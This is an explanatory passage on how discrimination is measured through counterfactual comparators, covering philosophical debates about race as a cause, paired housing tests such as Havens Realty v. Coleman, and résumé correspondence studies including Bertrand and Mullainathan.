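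A job applicant called Jamal has a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. A researcher changes the name on his résumé to Greg and leaves everything else the same. It is unclear whether Greg is the white applicant with whom Jamal should be compared, because most white Americans called Greg did not go to Howard, and some employers will assume that this Greg is Black.

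Suppose the researcher also prepares résumés with a degree from a mostly white university that is equally hard to get into, and sends each version to many employers. These are invented numbers of callbacks per 100 applications:

| | Howard | Mostly white university |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 6 | 8 |
| Greg | 7 | 12 |

Changing only the name on Jamal's actual résumé produces one more callback. The same change on a résumé that lists the other university produces four more, and changing both the name and the university on his actual résumé produces six more. To say how much worse employers treat Jamal because of his race, we have to decide which of these differences is relevant.

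### Eddie Murphy as Mr. White

In a 1984 sketch on the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up and explores New York as "Mr. White". He gets a newspaper for free. On a bus, the passengers start a party once the last Black man has got off. A white banker lends him $50,000 even though he has no collateral, credit or ID. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) treats the sketch as a comic audit study, in which researchers present decision-makers with similar candidates of different races.

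Kohler-Hausmann accepts that make-up would be a reasonable solution if the only obstacle were that people cannot change their race, but she says her objection is conceptual. In the framework of Holland and Rubin, an intervention happens at a particular moment and leaves the past as it was. She compares race with the inauguration of Hillary Clinton instead of Donald Trump in January 2017. You cannot study the effect of that change on the number of people riding the Washington Metro without also changing the votes and many other earlier events. Similarly, a Murphy who was white at 23 would have had a different life until then, and so perhaps a different education, sense of humour and way of speaking.

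Make-up avoids this only because it changes the outward signs of race and nothing else. Kohler-Hausmann argues that anyone who calls the effect of that change "the effect of race" has reduced race to skin colour, a name or some other sign. That is a mistake if race is a social construct, as most academics say they believe. On the constructivist view, institutions such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories that Americans now take for granted and gave certain physical features their significance.

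She imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist would not explain much by asking whether people would still step aside if a particular Royal had no cape, because the islanders are responding to what the cape means. Similarly, nobody could isolate the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay by stripping away history, language and institutions until only "Germanness" remained.

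Kohler-Hausmann argues that identical credentials don't make two candidates alike in everything but race. American schools are segregated and unequal, so an employer may assume that a Black applicant's high-school diploma represents a worse education than a white applicant's. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but the employer might make other assumptions about how he got there. Adding test scores doesn't help much, since they also reflect unequal schooling. An employer may also draw different conclusions from a Howard degree depending on whether Jamal or Greg holds it.

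### Discrimination as a thick concept

The Seventh Circuit's formula in *Carson*, which holds everything but race constant, has been popular among researchers as well as judges. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes it to support a causal theory of discrimination. The essay questions whether this is the right normative theory.

Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that discrimination is the causal effect of race. Her alternative relies on what the philosopher Bernard Williams called thick ethical concepts, which describe and evaluate an action at the same time. "Brutal" is thick, while "bad" is thin because it conveys only the speaker's disapproval. She argues that calling an action discriminatory means that it relies on or reproduces the social meaning of a category in a morally objectionable way. To apply the word, we need to know what the category consists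 of in a given society and have a moral view about how people should be treated in light of that.

Kohler-Hausmann uses the example of freckles to explain why she thinks causation is not enough to establish discrimination. If a police officer who hates freckles arrested someone because of them, the arrest would satisfy a but-for test. It would be irrational and mean, but there is no system of disadvantage based on freckles that would justify a special law. She also points out that people can agree on a counterfactual and disagree about whether it reveals discrimination. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that certain Asian American applicants with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 95 percent chance if Harvard had treated them as African American. Even if that figure is right, in her view, it does not settle whether Harvard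 wronged them.

She does not want to abandon audit studies. She thinks they provide evidence of discrimination because most people believe that employers should treat Black and white applicants with the same credentials alike. The researcher has built this belief into the design, which is easier to notice when people don't share the belief. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Holding the skirt constant does not make the two applicants equivalent, so whether this is sex discrimination depends on what we think employers may expect men and women to wear.

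She worries that the search for a comparator identical except for race has no natural stopping point. She had submitted an expert report in *United States v. Lamar* (2015), a New York case about 18 sting operations in which federal drug agents invited people to commit robberies. None of the 95 defendants was white. They asked the court to order disclosure of how the agents had chosen their targets. The judge refused, partly because the defendants could not point to a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but had not been targeted. She argues that in a segregated society, the authorities can nearly always find some difference between the Black people they target and the white people they don't.

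Weinberger accepts much of this but not the conclusion. Giving an ordinary islander a cape and stick would not explain why Royals are privileged, but it would be a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently. We may need history and moral argument to decide that the law should protect people from discrimination based on race but not on freckles. Once the law prohibits racial discrimination, a court can use a counterfactual to find out whether a particular employer broke it. Whatever race consists of, an employer who shows that a white applicant would have been treated just as badly has a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination.

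This reply works well for Murphy's newspaper, because nobody thinks that a shopkeeper has a reason to charge Black customers more. It works less well for the skirt, because the tester must decide which expectations about men and women are acceptable before choosing the comparator. Kohler-Hausmann is right that no experiment can decide that. Her argument is a better reason to question how people choose comparators than to give up counterfactual tests.

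### Changing what the employer perceives

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) tried to defend causal claims about race by studying the decision-maker, as Leavitt does with the prosecutor and the two case files. In Jamal's case, the treatment is the employer's perception of his race. His schooling and work history come before the employer reads his résumé, so the researcher can hold them constant without having to imagine Jamal with a different past.

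The choice of moment can change who the right comparator is. In a case Kohler-Hausmann describes, John MacDonald, an expert for the US government, analysed 20,059 forms that sheriff's deputies in Alamance County, North Carolina, had filled in after traffic stops. He estimated how being Latino affected a driver's chance of a warning, citation or arrest. The judge objected that he had not accounted for other differences between drivers, such as their attitude towards the deputy. But a driver may become hostile because the deputy was hostile to him for looking Latino. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, the right comparator may therefore be a non-Latino driver whom a deputy stopped for the same reason, whether or not he was equally rude afterwards.

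For the résumé, Greiner and Rubin's approach requires employers to perceive Jamal as Black and Greg as white. Suppose every employer takes Jamal for Black, but only one in four takes the Greg with a Howard degree for white. If the name matters only because of the race it suggests, the average increase of one callback per 100 comes entirely from that quarter of employers, among whom the increase must be four per 100 (0.25 × 4 = 1). An experiment that changes only the name would then greatly understate the effect of perceived race. Like their approach, this calculation also assumes that it makes no difference how an employer comes to perceive an applicant's race.

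Weinberger thinks perceived race is useful in such experiments but cannot replace race in every causal model. If earlier discrimination kept Jamal out of a better school, the perceptions of the employer now reading his résumé did not cause that. When a committee makes the decision, it may also be impossible to identify one person and one moment of perception.

A more fundamental objection concerns what is perceived. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine a society that believes in witches. An onlooker sees a woman wave a small stick and move her lips. If she has a pointed hat and warts, he sees a witch casting a spell. Without them, he sees a lady talking to herself. It would be misleading to say that he perceives the same action in both cases and merely adds the fact that one woman is a witch.

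They argue that race works in a similar way, and cite a psychological finding that people are more likely to regard a push as violent if the person pushing is Black. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may be surprised that a Black suspect has no previous arrests, but not that a white suspect has none. If both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the white suspect would be the surprising one. Giving two people the same record, or giving Jamal and Greg degrees from Howard, makes them more alike in one respect and less alike in another.

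Researchers usually write the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where Y is the decision, D is the suspect's perceived race (b for Black and w for white), X is the rest of the file, and E is the average over many decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the comma between D and X, because it suggests that the prosecutor perceives a race and, separately, a record. They prefer a single bundled treatment, such as "a Black suspect with no previous arrests".

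The new notation would change how an experiment is interpreted, but not its result. Two stacks of files that differ only in the suspect's stated race produce the same difference in charging rates whether or not the notation includes a comma. In a 2022 study, Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at similar rates if the files contained similar charges, criminal records and other details, and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this is evidence of equal treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat Black and white suspects alike when they have the same number of arrests. Someone who thinks that biased policing inflates Black suspects' records might expect a fair prosecutor to charge them less often than white suspects with the same record.

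They also identify an inconsistency in some research. If seeing a Black name makes an employer think the applicant is poor, that belief is part of the name's effect. A researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of perceived race should let that belief vary. Many instead add information about income to make the applicants comparable. This can be a sensible way to test whether employers treat equally well-off applicants alike, but it removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. A defender of Greiner and Rubin can accept this and specify which effect is of interest.

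### A bundle of sticks

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) agree that race is a social construct and think this makes it easier to study. They describe race as a bundle of sticks that includes names, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers cannot replace the whole bundle, but they can change one stick. In the résumé experiment, the name is one stick and the degree from Howard might be another.

This gives the result of changing only the name a modest and clear meaning, as the effect of one component with the rest held constant. But the table shows that a component need not have one fixed effect. The name makes a difference of one callback per 100 when paired with Howard and four when paired with the other university. Kohler-Hausmann objects that components get their influence from how they fit together, so we cannot assume that each would have the same effect in a different arrangement. Weinberger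 adds that the theory does not specify what belongs in the bundle. It also doesn't explain why the researcher should replace Jamal with Greg in particular. Replacing Jamal with Darnell would change the same component without making anyone think the applicant was white.

*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which reviews this debate as it bears on educational testing, mentions VanderWeele and Robinson's related proposal to study interventions on things society can change, such as education and income. For example, one could ask how much of a racial gap in health would remain if Black families had the same distribution of incomes as white families. The question is useful for policy, but it does not give Jamal a comparator. Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that race would affect health in the same way in a society with that equality.

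### Forged paintings and signals of race

Weinberger's own proposal keeps race in the model but does not require changing anyone's race. Suppose you want to know whether a painting is expensive because it is authentic. You cannot turn a forgery into an original, but you can tell buyers that the original is a forgery and see how much they offer, while the painting itself remains authentic. Authenticity is valuable only because people have decided to value it, but it is still distinct from the certificate that attests to it.

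A name on a résumé serves the same role as the certificate. In Weinberger's notation, C is a category such as race, S is a signal of it, and Y is the outcome. Outside the experiment, people in category c usually have signal s, and people in category c′ usually have signal s′. The researcher leaves the applicant in category c but changes the signal from s to s′, the signal the applicant would probably have had in category c′. Weinberger calls this signal manipulation. Any change in Y shows how the category influences the outcome through that signal. Greg is therefore a suitable replacement for Jamal, but Darnell is not, because it signals the same race as Jamal.

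Researchers can also study signals other than names, without changing the signal themselves. A 2006 study by Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that police can see a driver's race in daylight but not in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of those stopped by day, this suggests that officers are using what they can see.

Changing only Jamal's name is a poor test on this account. Weinberger says a résumé experiment would fail if employers could still infer the applicant's race from his college. The researcher could instead send out résumés that list the other university, where the name makes a difference of four callbacks. But if the complainant is a real Jamal who went to Howard, those résumés describe a different applicant. They show how employers respond to a Black name, but not to that name combined with a Howard degree.

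Weinberger also suggests that discrimination requires an accurate perception of race. If so, an employer who rejects a white man after mistaking him for Black has not discriminated against him on grounds of race, which Weinberger admits is controversial. Under British law, this is discrimination. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give nearly the same case, in which the applicant has an African-sounding name, as an example of direct race discrimination. The rest of Weinberger's account does not depend on this point.

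A greater difficulty is that the list of signals may be endless. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man delivered Hillary Clinton's words with her gestures and a woman delivered Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the real one. They thought he smiled too much, and some found him effeminate. This result doesn't rule out sex discrimination against Clinton, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, or changed his voice and some of his words. But with each such change, the play would show less about Clinton and more about how people treat male and female politicians in general.

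Job interviews have the same problem, since whether a joke seems inappropriate can depend on who tells it. Weinberger concludes that causal tests work best in narrow settings with few signals, and that in some settings they make no sense. He also concedes that his method cannot separate race from class. If employers think that Jamal is poor as well as Black, the researcher has to decide whether Greg should seem equally poor, and the theory of signals doesn't help with that. Still, he thinks it would be a disaster for the law to give up the causal approach altogether, because courts could no longer distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of race from one who simply dislikes that person.

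### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues dispute the third premise of the modularity problem. They agree that race is a social construct but deny that this prevents it from being a cause. Their method, causal abstraction, relates two descriptions of the same situation. The low-level description lists particular features, such as an applicant's name and university. The high-level description contains a variable for race, which summarises some of those features. The researcher has to state which features the variable summarises and which combinations of them count as each value, which Mossé and colleagues call an alignment.

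Intervening on race then means changing together all the features that make it up. Race has to be separable from the other variables in the high-level description, such as relevant work experience. It doesn't have to be separable from its own components, and it isn't, just as total cholesterol isn't separable from its components.

The résumé can be compared in two ways. If the name counts as part of race but the university does not, Jamal's comparator is Greg with a degree from Howard, and the difference is one callback per 100. If both count as part of race, his comparator is Greg with a degree from the other university, and the difference is six callbacks per 100. The second comparison can be challenged on the facts, since employers may not see a Howard degree as a sign of race. It can also be challenged on moral grounds, since an employer who prefers the other university because its graduates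 have done better in the job might have a legitimate reason, and this comparison would count that reason as part of race.

An alignment can also group together features that have different effects. If the name alone makes an applicant count as Black, then both Jamals in the table do, but one gets six callbacks and the other eight. "What would happen if the applicant were Black?" therefore has no single answer until we specify where he studied, which is the same problem as in the cholesterol example. Causal abstraction makes the choice of alignment explicit, but we still have to make it. Kohler-Hausmann could say that the alignment is her moral and social theory under another name, but she would then have to give up the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination at all.

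Part of this disagreement is metaphysical, because whether a degree from Howard is a component of race, an effect of race or merely a signal of it depends on what race is. But a researcher who sends out all four résumés will get the same four callback rates whichever answer is correct. The dispute about the study is over which difference between those rates should be called the effect of race. Neither the metaphysics nor the callback rates can settle whether an employer may treat the two universities differently, which is a moral and legal question.

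Leavitt separates two ideas of race that lead to different comparisons. Nearly everyone agrees that racial categories involve membership in a group, which people justify by appeal to descent. On one view, race is only this membership, so the second file should change the applicant's membership and keep his degree. On a "thick" view, a racial category also includes the nonracial attributes that membership makes more likely, so a comparison that tests for an effect of race need not hold everything else equal. Alvarez and Ruggieri's adjusted comparators address a similar concern, although their equations still treat race as a separate variable.

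The thick view creates a problem for individual complainants. If every attribute that is more common among white applicants may change along with race, Jamal's comparator becomes a typical white applicant. The comparison then measures the gap between the groups, which may be large even if the employer ignores race. To test for direct discrimination, someone who holds the thick view therefore still needs to say which attributes should stay the same.

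*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), a paper on algorithms that help decide whom to suspect of a crime, proposes keeping race the same and imagining a society without the unjust processes that produced the evidence. It also raises the objection that removing segregation while keeping the rest of American life may be no more coherent than changing race by itself, because segregation has influenced so much of that life. Without segregation, there might be no historically Black universities, and we could not know where Jamal would have studied.

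A court hearing his claim only has to work out why one employer rejected him. If the employer interviewed a white Howard graduate with a similar record, the degree alone cannot explain the rejection. If it interviewed only white graduates of other universities, a British tribunal could treat them as evidential comparators and ask the employer why it preferred those universities. The tribunal would have to decide whether that reason was genuine and whether it was really about race, but it would not have to decide whether a Howard degree is part of being Black.

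## Matched testers sent to the same decision-maker

Jamal's employer may never have interviewed a white applicant who resembles him closely enough to be useful. An investigator can then supply the missing comparator by sending one. In situation testing, which Americans usually call paired testing or auditing, two people who differ in a protected attribute make the same request to the same decision-maker and present matching histories. (Computer scientists have borrowed the name for a method that searches records of past decisions.)

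Scholars and community groups first tried the method in American housing in the 1950s, according to *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015). Housing suits the method because landlords and estate agents ask customers about few traits, so two testers can give nearly identical answers to everything an agent is likely to ask.

### The procedure

Oh and Yinger divide a research study into six steps:

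1. The coordinator selects testers who can pass for typical homeseekers and have no unusual traits that might affect how an agent treats them.
2. The testers learn their role. They will ask about an advertised home, then about similar ones, and express no other preferences.
3. The coordinator draws a random sample of advertisements. Each one becomes the basis of a test.
4. The coordinator pairs the testers and gives both an income and household that would qualify them for that particular home.
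5. The testers contact the agent separately, in random order, close together but not so close that the agent becomes suspicious.
6. Each tester fills in a form without talking to the other. The coordinator goes through it with the tester, then compares the two forms.

The forms cover whether the agent made an appointment, which homes the agent mentioned and showed, and the rent and deposit.

In tests meant for enforcement, coordinators usually give the tester from the disadvantaged group slightly better qualifications. This makes worse treatment harder to explain away, as in the case of the man of Chinese origin who lost out to less qualified colleagues. But an agent who cares about income may treat this tester better because of those qualifications, which can hide some discrimination.

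### Testing after a refusal

A complaint identifies the landlord, so the investigator does not need a sample of advertisements. Suppose the landlord told a Black woman that a flat was taken. The investigator quickly sends a white tester to ask for the same flat. If the landlord offers it to the tester, it was probably still available when she asked. HUD, the US housing department, gives a similar example of circumstantial evidence, in which a tenant sees the landlord still showing an apartment to people who look like prospective tenants. The evidence also resembles the last part of Green's original prima facie case, that the company kept looking for applicants after rejecting him.

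But this tester cannot establish why the landlord turned the complainant away. The landlord may have disliked something she said, or another tenant may have pulled out in the meantime. The investigator therefore also sends a Black tester with the same finances, and preferably a second white tester after her. If only the Black tester is told that the flat is unavailable, the landlord has to explain why it became unavailable and then available again. Oh and Yinger mention that some enforcement groups use teams of three, though researchers rarely do because of the cost.

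The Habitat Group, a publisher of newsletters for landlords, describes a US government lawsuit in which a third visit would have helped. According to the government, a housing authority showed a white tester three vacant apartments and told a Black tester the next day that it had none. All three apartments are unlikely to have been rented overnight, but a white tester sent on the third day could have checked whether they were still available.

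### Testers in American courts

The leading American case on testers is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced by Justia, sets out the allegations. Sylvia Coleman, who is Black, and Kent Willis, who is white, worked as testers for a non-profit organisation in Richmond, Virginia. On 14, 21 and 23 March 1978, each asked Havens about apartments. Each time, Havens told Coleman it had none and told Willis it had vacancies. On 6 July it did the same with Coleman and another white tester. A week later it turned away Paul Coles, a Black man who really wanted to rent. His claim went to trial, and the court found that Havens had engaged in unlawful racial steering, the practice of directing people towards or away from homes according to race.

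The trial court had dismissed the testers' own claims because it thought they lacked standing, the right to sue that comes from having suffered an injury. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Coleman did have standing. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person," because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available, so Coleman had a right to the truth even if she expected a lie and never wanted an apartment. Willis had no such claim as a tester because Havens had told him the truth, though his treatment was essential evidence for Coleman's claim.

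The ruling depends on the wording of the statute, which requires a genuine offer from the customer in the provision on refusals to rent or sell, but not in the one on false information. Standing did not help Coleman much, because she had missed the 180-day deadline for her claim as a tester. The non-profit could still seek damages if it proved that Havens's practices had impaired its counselling and drained its resources.

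Testers have to deceive people who may have done nothing wrong. The Seventh Circuit accepted this in *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), calling the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination". The court added that tests also benefit unbiased landlords by quickly dispelling false accusations. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) quotes the passage.

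The federal government has run its own tests since 1992. According to the Department of Justice's *Fair Housing Testing Program*, by February 2025 it had resolved 111 cases with evidence from these tests and recovered more than $15.3 million. Most of the cases concerned agents who misstated which homes were available or offered different terms. The latest case that the department's *Housing and Civil Enforcement Cases* attributes to the programme is a complaint of 25 September 2026 against Stagg Group. The government alleges that the company built at least six residential properties in New York without required accessibility features. An investigator can establish this without a comparator, by checking the buildings for those features.

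Private groups do much of the other testing. *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints* (Han, 2026) reports that one such group filed complaints against the landlord Greystar in July 2026, after tests in six states and Washington, D.C. These groups' funding is insecure. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes federal attempts to defund local groups, which forced some to close temporarily and most to cut services. In August, a federal judge blocked a plan that would have ended grants to more than 100 of them, according to *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026).

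### Testers in Europe

European practice varies by country. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* says that some national jurisdictions accept evidence from situation testing, and describes a Swedish case in which the Supreme Court allowed students who had tested nightclubs to sue. Equinet (2024), the network of equality bodies, reports that Belgium's equality body, Unia, uses tests to prove discrimination in housing and employment. Austria's equality ombud has tested the rental market for research and to raise awareness. A Latvian study, *Situācijas testēšanas*, also lists Hungary, France and the Czech Republic among the countries with more experience, and says that test results can start a court case or support an existing one. Even so, Equinet's announcement of a 2024 seminar on situation testing called the method under-used.

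A test could be particularly useful where the complainant needs prima facie evidence to shift the burden of proof. Under Britain's *Madarassy* judgment, a difference in race and a difference in treatment are not enough on their own. A matched pair offers more because the coordinator has removed most of the ordinary reasons for treating two people differently, although the difference in treatment could still be due to chance.

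### One pair and many pairs

Suppose that nobody discriminates and that each tester independently succeeds 30 percent of the time. The possible results for a pair are:

| | White tester succeeds | White tester fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black tester succeeds | 9% | 21% |
| Black tester fails | 21% | 49% |

Even when the decision-maker is entirely fair, 21 percent of pairs end with only the white tester succeeding. One such split therefore proves little. A decision-maker who rejected every Black applicant would produce it in only 30 percent of pairs, because the white tester would fail in the rest. The split is thus only 30/21, or about 1.4, times as likely with total exclusion as with no discrimination.

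More generally, if a tester who faces no discrimination succeeds with probability p, a split against the Black tester has probability p(1 − p) under a fair decision-maker and p under one who excludes all Black people. The second probability is 1/(1 − p) times the first, or 10 times at a success rate of 90 percent. A single pair is therefore much more informative when almost everyone should succeed, as in asking whether a newly advertised flat is available, than when most applicants fail anyway.

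Repeating the test helps when success rates are low. Pairs whose members get the same result don't show the direction of any bias, so the investigator can set them aside and count only the splits, where one tester succeeds and the other doesn't. If a split is equally likely to go either way, the probability that six splits all go against the Black tester is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. At a success rate of 30 percent, 42 percent of pairs split, so it takes about 14 pairs on average to get six splits. If one of the six goes the other way, the evidence is much weaker, because at least five out of six will go against the Black tester by chance 7 times in 64, or about 11 percent of the time.

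These figures assume that the investigator decides in advance how many splits to collect and reports all of them. An organisation that collected six splits from each of 64 fair landlords should expect all six to go against the Black tester for about one landlord.

The testers' results may also not be independent, because both depend on whether there is a vacancy and perhaps on the agent's mood that day. Suppose a flat is available on half of all days, and each tester then has a 60 percent chance of getting it. Each still succeeds 30 percent of the time overall, but a split against the Black tester happens by chance in only 12 percent of pairs (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4). The coin-toss calculation for Havens's four splits gives 1 in 16, which makes chance seem too plausible an explanation. Havens's staff had answered a factual question, and two opposite answers on the same day are hard to explain unless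 apartments were becoming available or being rented within hours.

The order of visits can also make the results more likely to favour one tester over the other. In the first national housing study, in 1977, Black testers always went first when renting, and white testers always went first when buying. If homes were rented or sold between visits, that order would make discrimination look rarer among landlords and more common among sellers. Later studies randomised the order.

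### More than 8,000 tests

The 1977 study was the first of four. HUD commissioned the most recent, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), which covered 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test paired a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age. Both asked about a randomly selected advertised home for which they were clearly well qualified. Turner and colleagues compared whether each tester got an appointment, how many homes the agent mentioned, and how many the agent showed them.

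Agents rarely turned anyone away completely. They more often told the minority tester about fewer homes:

| Testers, compared with white partners | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black buyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Hispanic buyers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

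On an overall measure of treatment, agents favoured the white renter over the Black one in 28.4 percent of tests and the Black renter in 19.6 percent. Researchers call the 28.4 percent the gross measure and the difference, 8.8 percentage points, the net measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, the net measure equals δ, the difference between the two testers' chances of success, because the pairs in which both succeed cancel out.

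If every test that favoured the Black renter did so by chance, and chance results are equally likely to favour either tester, then chance also explains 19.6 of the 28.4 points, or about seven in ten of the tests that favoured the white renter. But some agents may have systematically favoured Black renters, for instance in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the net measure as a lower bound. They also expect their results to understate discrimination because other research found more of it against testers with marginal finances.

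The crudest form of discrimination, telling only the white tester that the advertised home is available, has become much rarer. It happened in 30 percent of rental tests pairing a white and a Black tester in 1977 and in 5 percent in 2012, when the net measure was zero. The studies differed too much for an exact comparison, but the trend matters for individual complaints. An investigator who checks only whether a flat is still on offer will miss a landlord who shows it to everyone but tells only white people about other available flats.

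### What can go wrong with human testers

Nobody can randomly assign a race to a human tester, so the two members of a pair may differ in ways the coordinator did not match. Oh and Yinger report that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman thought such differences could cause serious bias in either direction, while Yinger thought that unlikely. The national study of 2000 recorded testers' real incomes and education, and taking these into account barely changed the results, though other differences could still have mattered.

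Repeating a test with the same two people does not solve this problem. If the Black tester is abrupt, six splits may show only that agents dislike abrupt people. The coordinator should therefore use several pairs. Sending some pairs of white testers would also help show how often agents treat two similar people differently for reasons unrelated to race.

Testers who know the purpose of a study may look for discrimination, or behave in a way that provokes it. One remedy is to tell them only that they are helping with research on how agents market homes. The coordinators of the 1989 and 2000 studies decided against this, partly because they trained testers of different races together to give everyone the same instructions, and the testers might have guessed the purpose from the group's makeup. They also had to prepare testers for how agents might react. In 1989 one agent visibly reacted when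 a Black tester got out of the car, and then the agent got into another car and drove off. Testers who know the purpose can still record facts that leave little room for interpretation, such as addresses and rents, before they learn how their partners fared.

A script keeps the testers' questions similar, but the testers can't control the whole conversation. A tester may ask fewer questions because the agent is unfriendly. If the coordinator treats this as a flaw in the match and discards the test, the results will leave out some of the discrimination. A recording, where the law allows one, would show who changed the tone.

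A tester's race may also be less obvious to the agent than to the coordinator. Turner and colleagues asked three people to judge each tester's race or ethnicity from the tester's name and recorded speech, and three others to judge it from the name, the recording and a photograph. Minority testers whom the raters could readily identify experienced more discrimination than those who might pass for white. When an agent takes a minority tester for white, equal treatment is no evidence that the agent treats minority customers equally.

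Some landlords have learned to avoid detection. Freiberg and Squires describe cases in New York in which agents told both testers that someone had already applied for the only apartment. Each tester then returned with a partner of the same race posing as a spouse. The agents told the white couples that several apartments were now free, but offered the Black couples nothing. If the testers had visited only once, they would have appeared to receive equal treatment. Other landlords never advertise, so a study that samples advertisements will miss them. Follow-up visits and investigations designed around a particular landlord can address these problems, but they cost more and are harder to standardise.

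### From the testers back to the complainant

Even a perfect series of tests shows only how the landlord treated the testers, who stand in for the complainant, and a court must infer from this why he refused the complainant earlier. The inference is strongest if the same agent was responsible, the same flat was on offer and little time had passed. Coles could not point to the same flat, but Havens turned him away only a week after its last false answer to Coleman, and the inference is stronger still if the same agent dealt with everyone. If the tests follow a complaint, the landlord may know about it and be on his best behaviour, so equal treatment does little to clear him.

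The testers must also resemble the complainant in whatever else the landlord cares about. Imagine a landlord who rejects all Black applicants and everyone with a dog. A Black woman with a dog complains, and the investigator sends six pairs of testers without dogs. Each time, the landlord accepts the white tester and rejects the Black one. He discriminates, but he would have refused this woman even if she had been white, because of her dog. She is in the same position as the Black workers in the bottom half of the *Carson* ranking, whom the employer would have dismissed anyway. The investigator could have discovered this by giving both testers a dog and an income and family like hers.

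Testers cannot copy every circumstance. If the landlord says he refused the complainant because she insulted him on the telephone, no tester can repeat that call. The court has to decide whether to believe him, and it can consider that he also turned away six polite Black testers.

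## Written applications that differ in a name

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers written applications from fictitious people instead of using human testers. Two testers can never be fully matched in voice, manner and their idea of what the test is for. With written applications, researchers choose every word the employer reads and signal the protected attribute with one detail, often the name. Philosophers disagree about whether changing a name amounts to changing race, but researchers can measure the effect of the name either way.

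Ideally, researchers would send one employer the same résumé twice, once from Jamal and once from Greg, but most employers would notice. The two résumés therefore need different schools, past jobs and layouts, which can make Jamal and Greg less closely matched than two good testers. Researchers can test a language model by swapping only the names, because it can process each version separately.

Random assignment makes up for this. A computer decides which résumé gets which name, so every résumé has the same chance of carrying a Black one. Over thousands of applications, the two sets of résumés will have nearly the same average experience and education, and will also be alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. The researchers don't have to find a similar person or choose a distance d. They estimate

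δ = P(callback | white name) − P(callback | Black name),

where a callback is usually an invitation to an interview. This is an average effect, the second of Holland's two ways around the fundamental problem of causal inference.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

In the best-known correspondence study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan built on British studies going back to 1970. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service.

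Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job-search websites, altered them, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. Most employers received two from each group. One stronger and one weaker résumé, chosen at random, got Black names, and the other two got white names. The researchers chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and then asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black according to the birth records but which many people don't perceive that way.

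| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |

Applicants with white-sounding names had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, while those with Black-sounding names had to answer about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. They had thought better credentials might reassure employers about Black applicants, but a stronger résumé helped white applicants more.

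### Eighty-three thousand applications to 108 companies

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether discrimination is spread evenly across companies or concentrated in a few, so they applied many times to each of 108 large companies. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications to each, four with Black names and four with white ones. In the end they sent 83,643 applications.

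Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. After adjustment for other traits on the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

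Applicants with white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black names in the 2004 study, but only 9 percent more in the later one. Kline and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and others, in which white applicants in recent US studies typically received 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants. But these ratios depend heavily on how many applicants employers call back overall. Between the two studies, the gap in percentage points fell only from 3.2 to about 2, while the overall contact rate roughly tripled. The studies also approached different kinds of employers, so their results can't show how much discrimination has declined.

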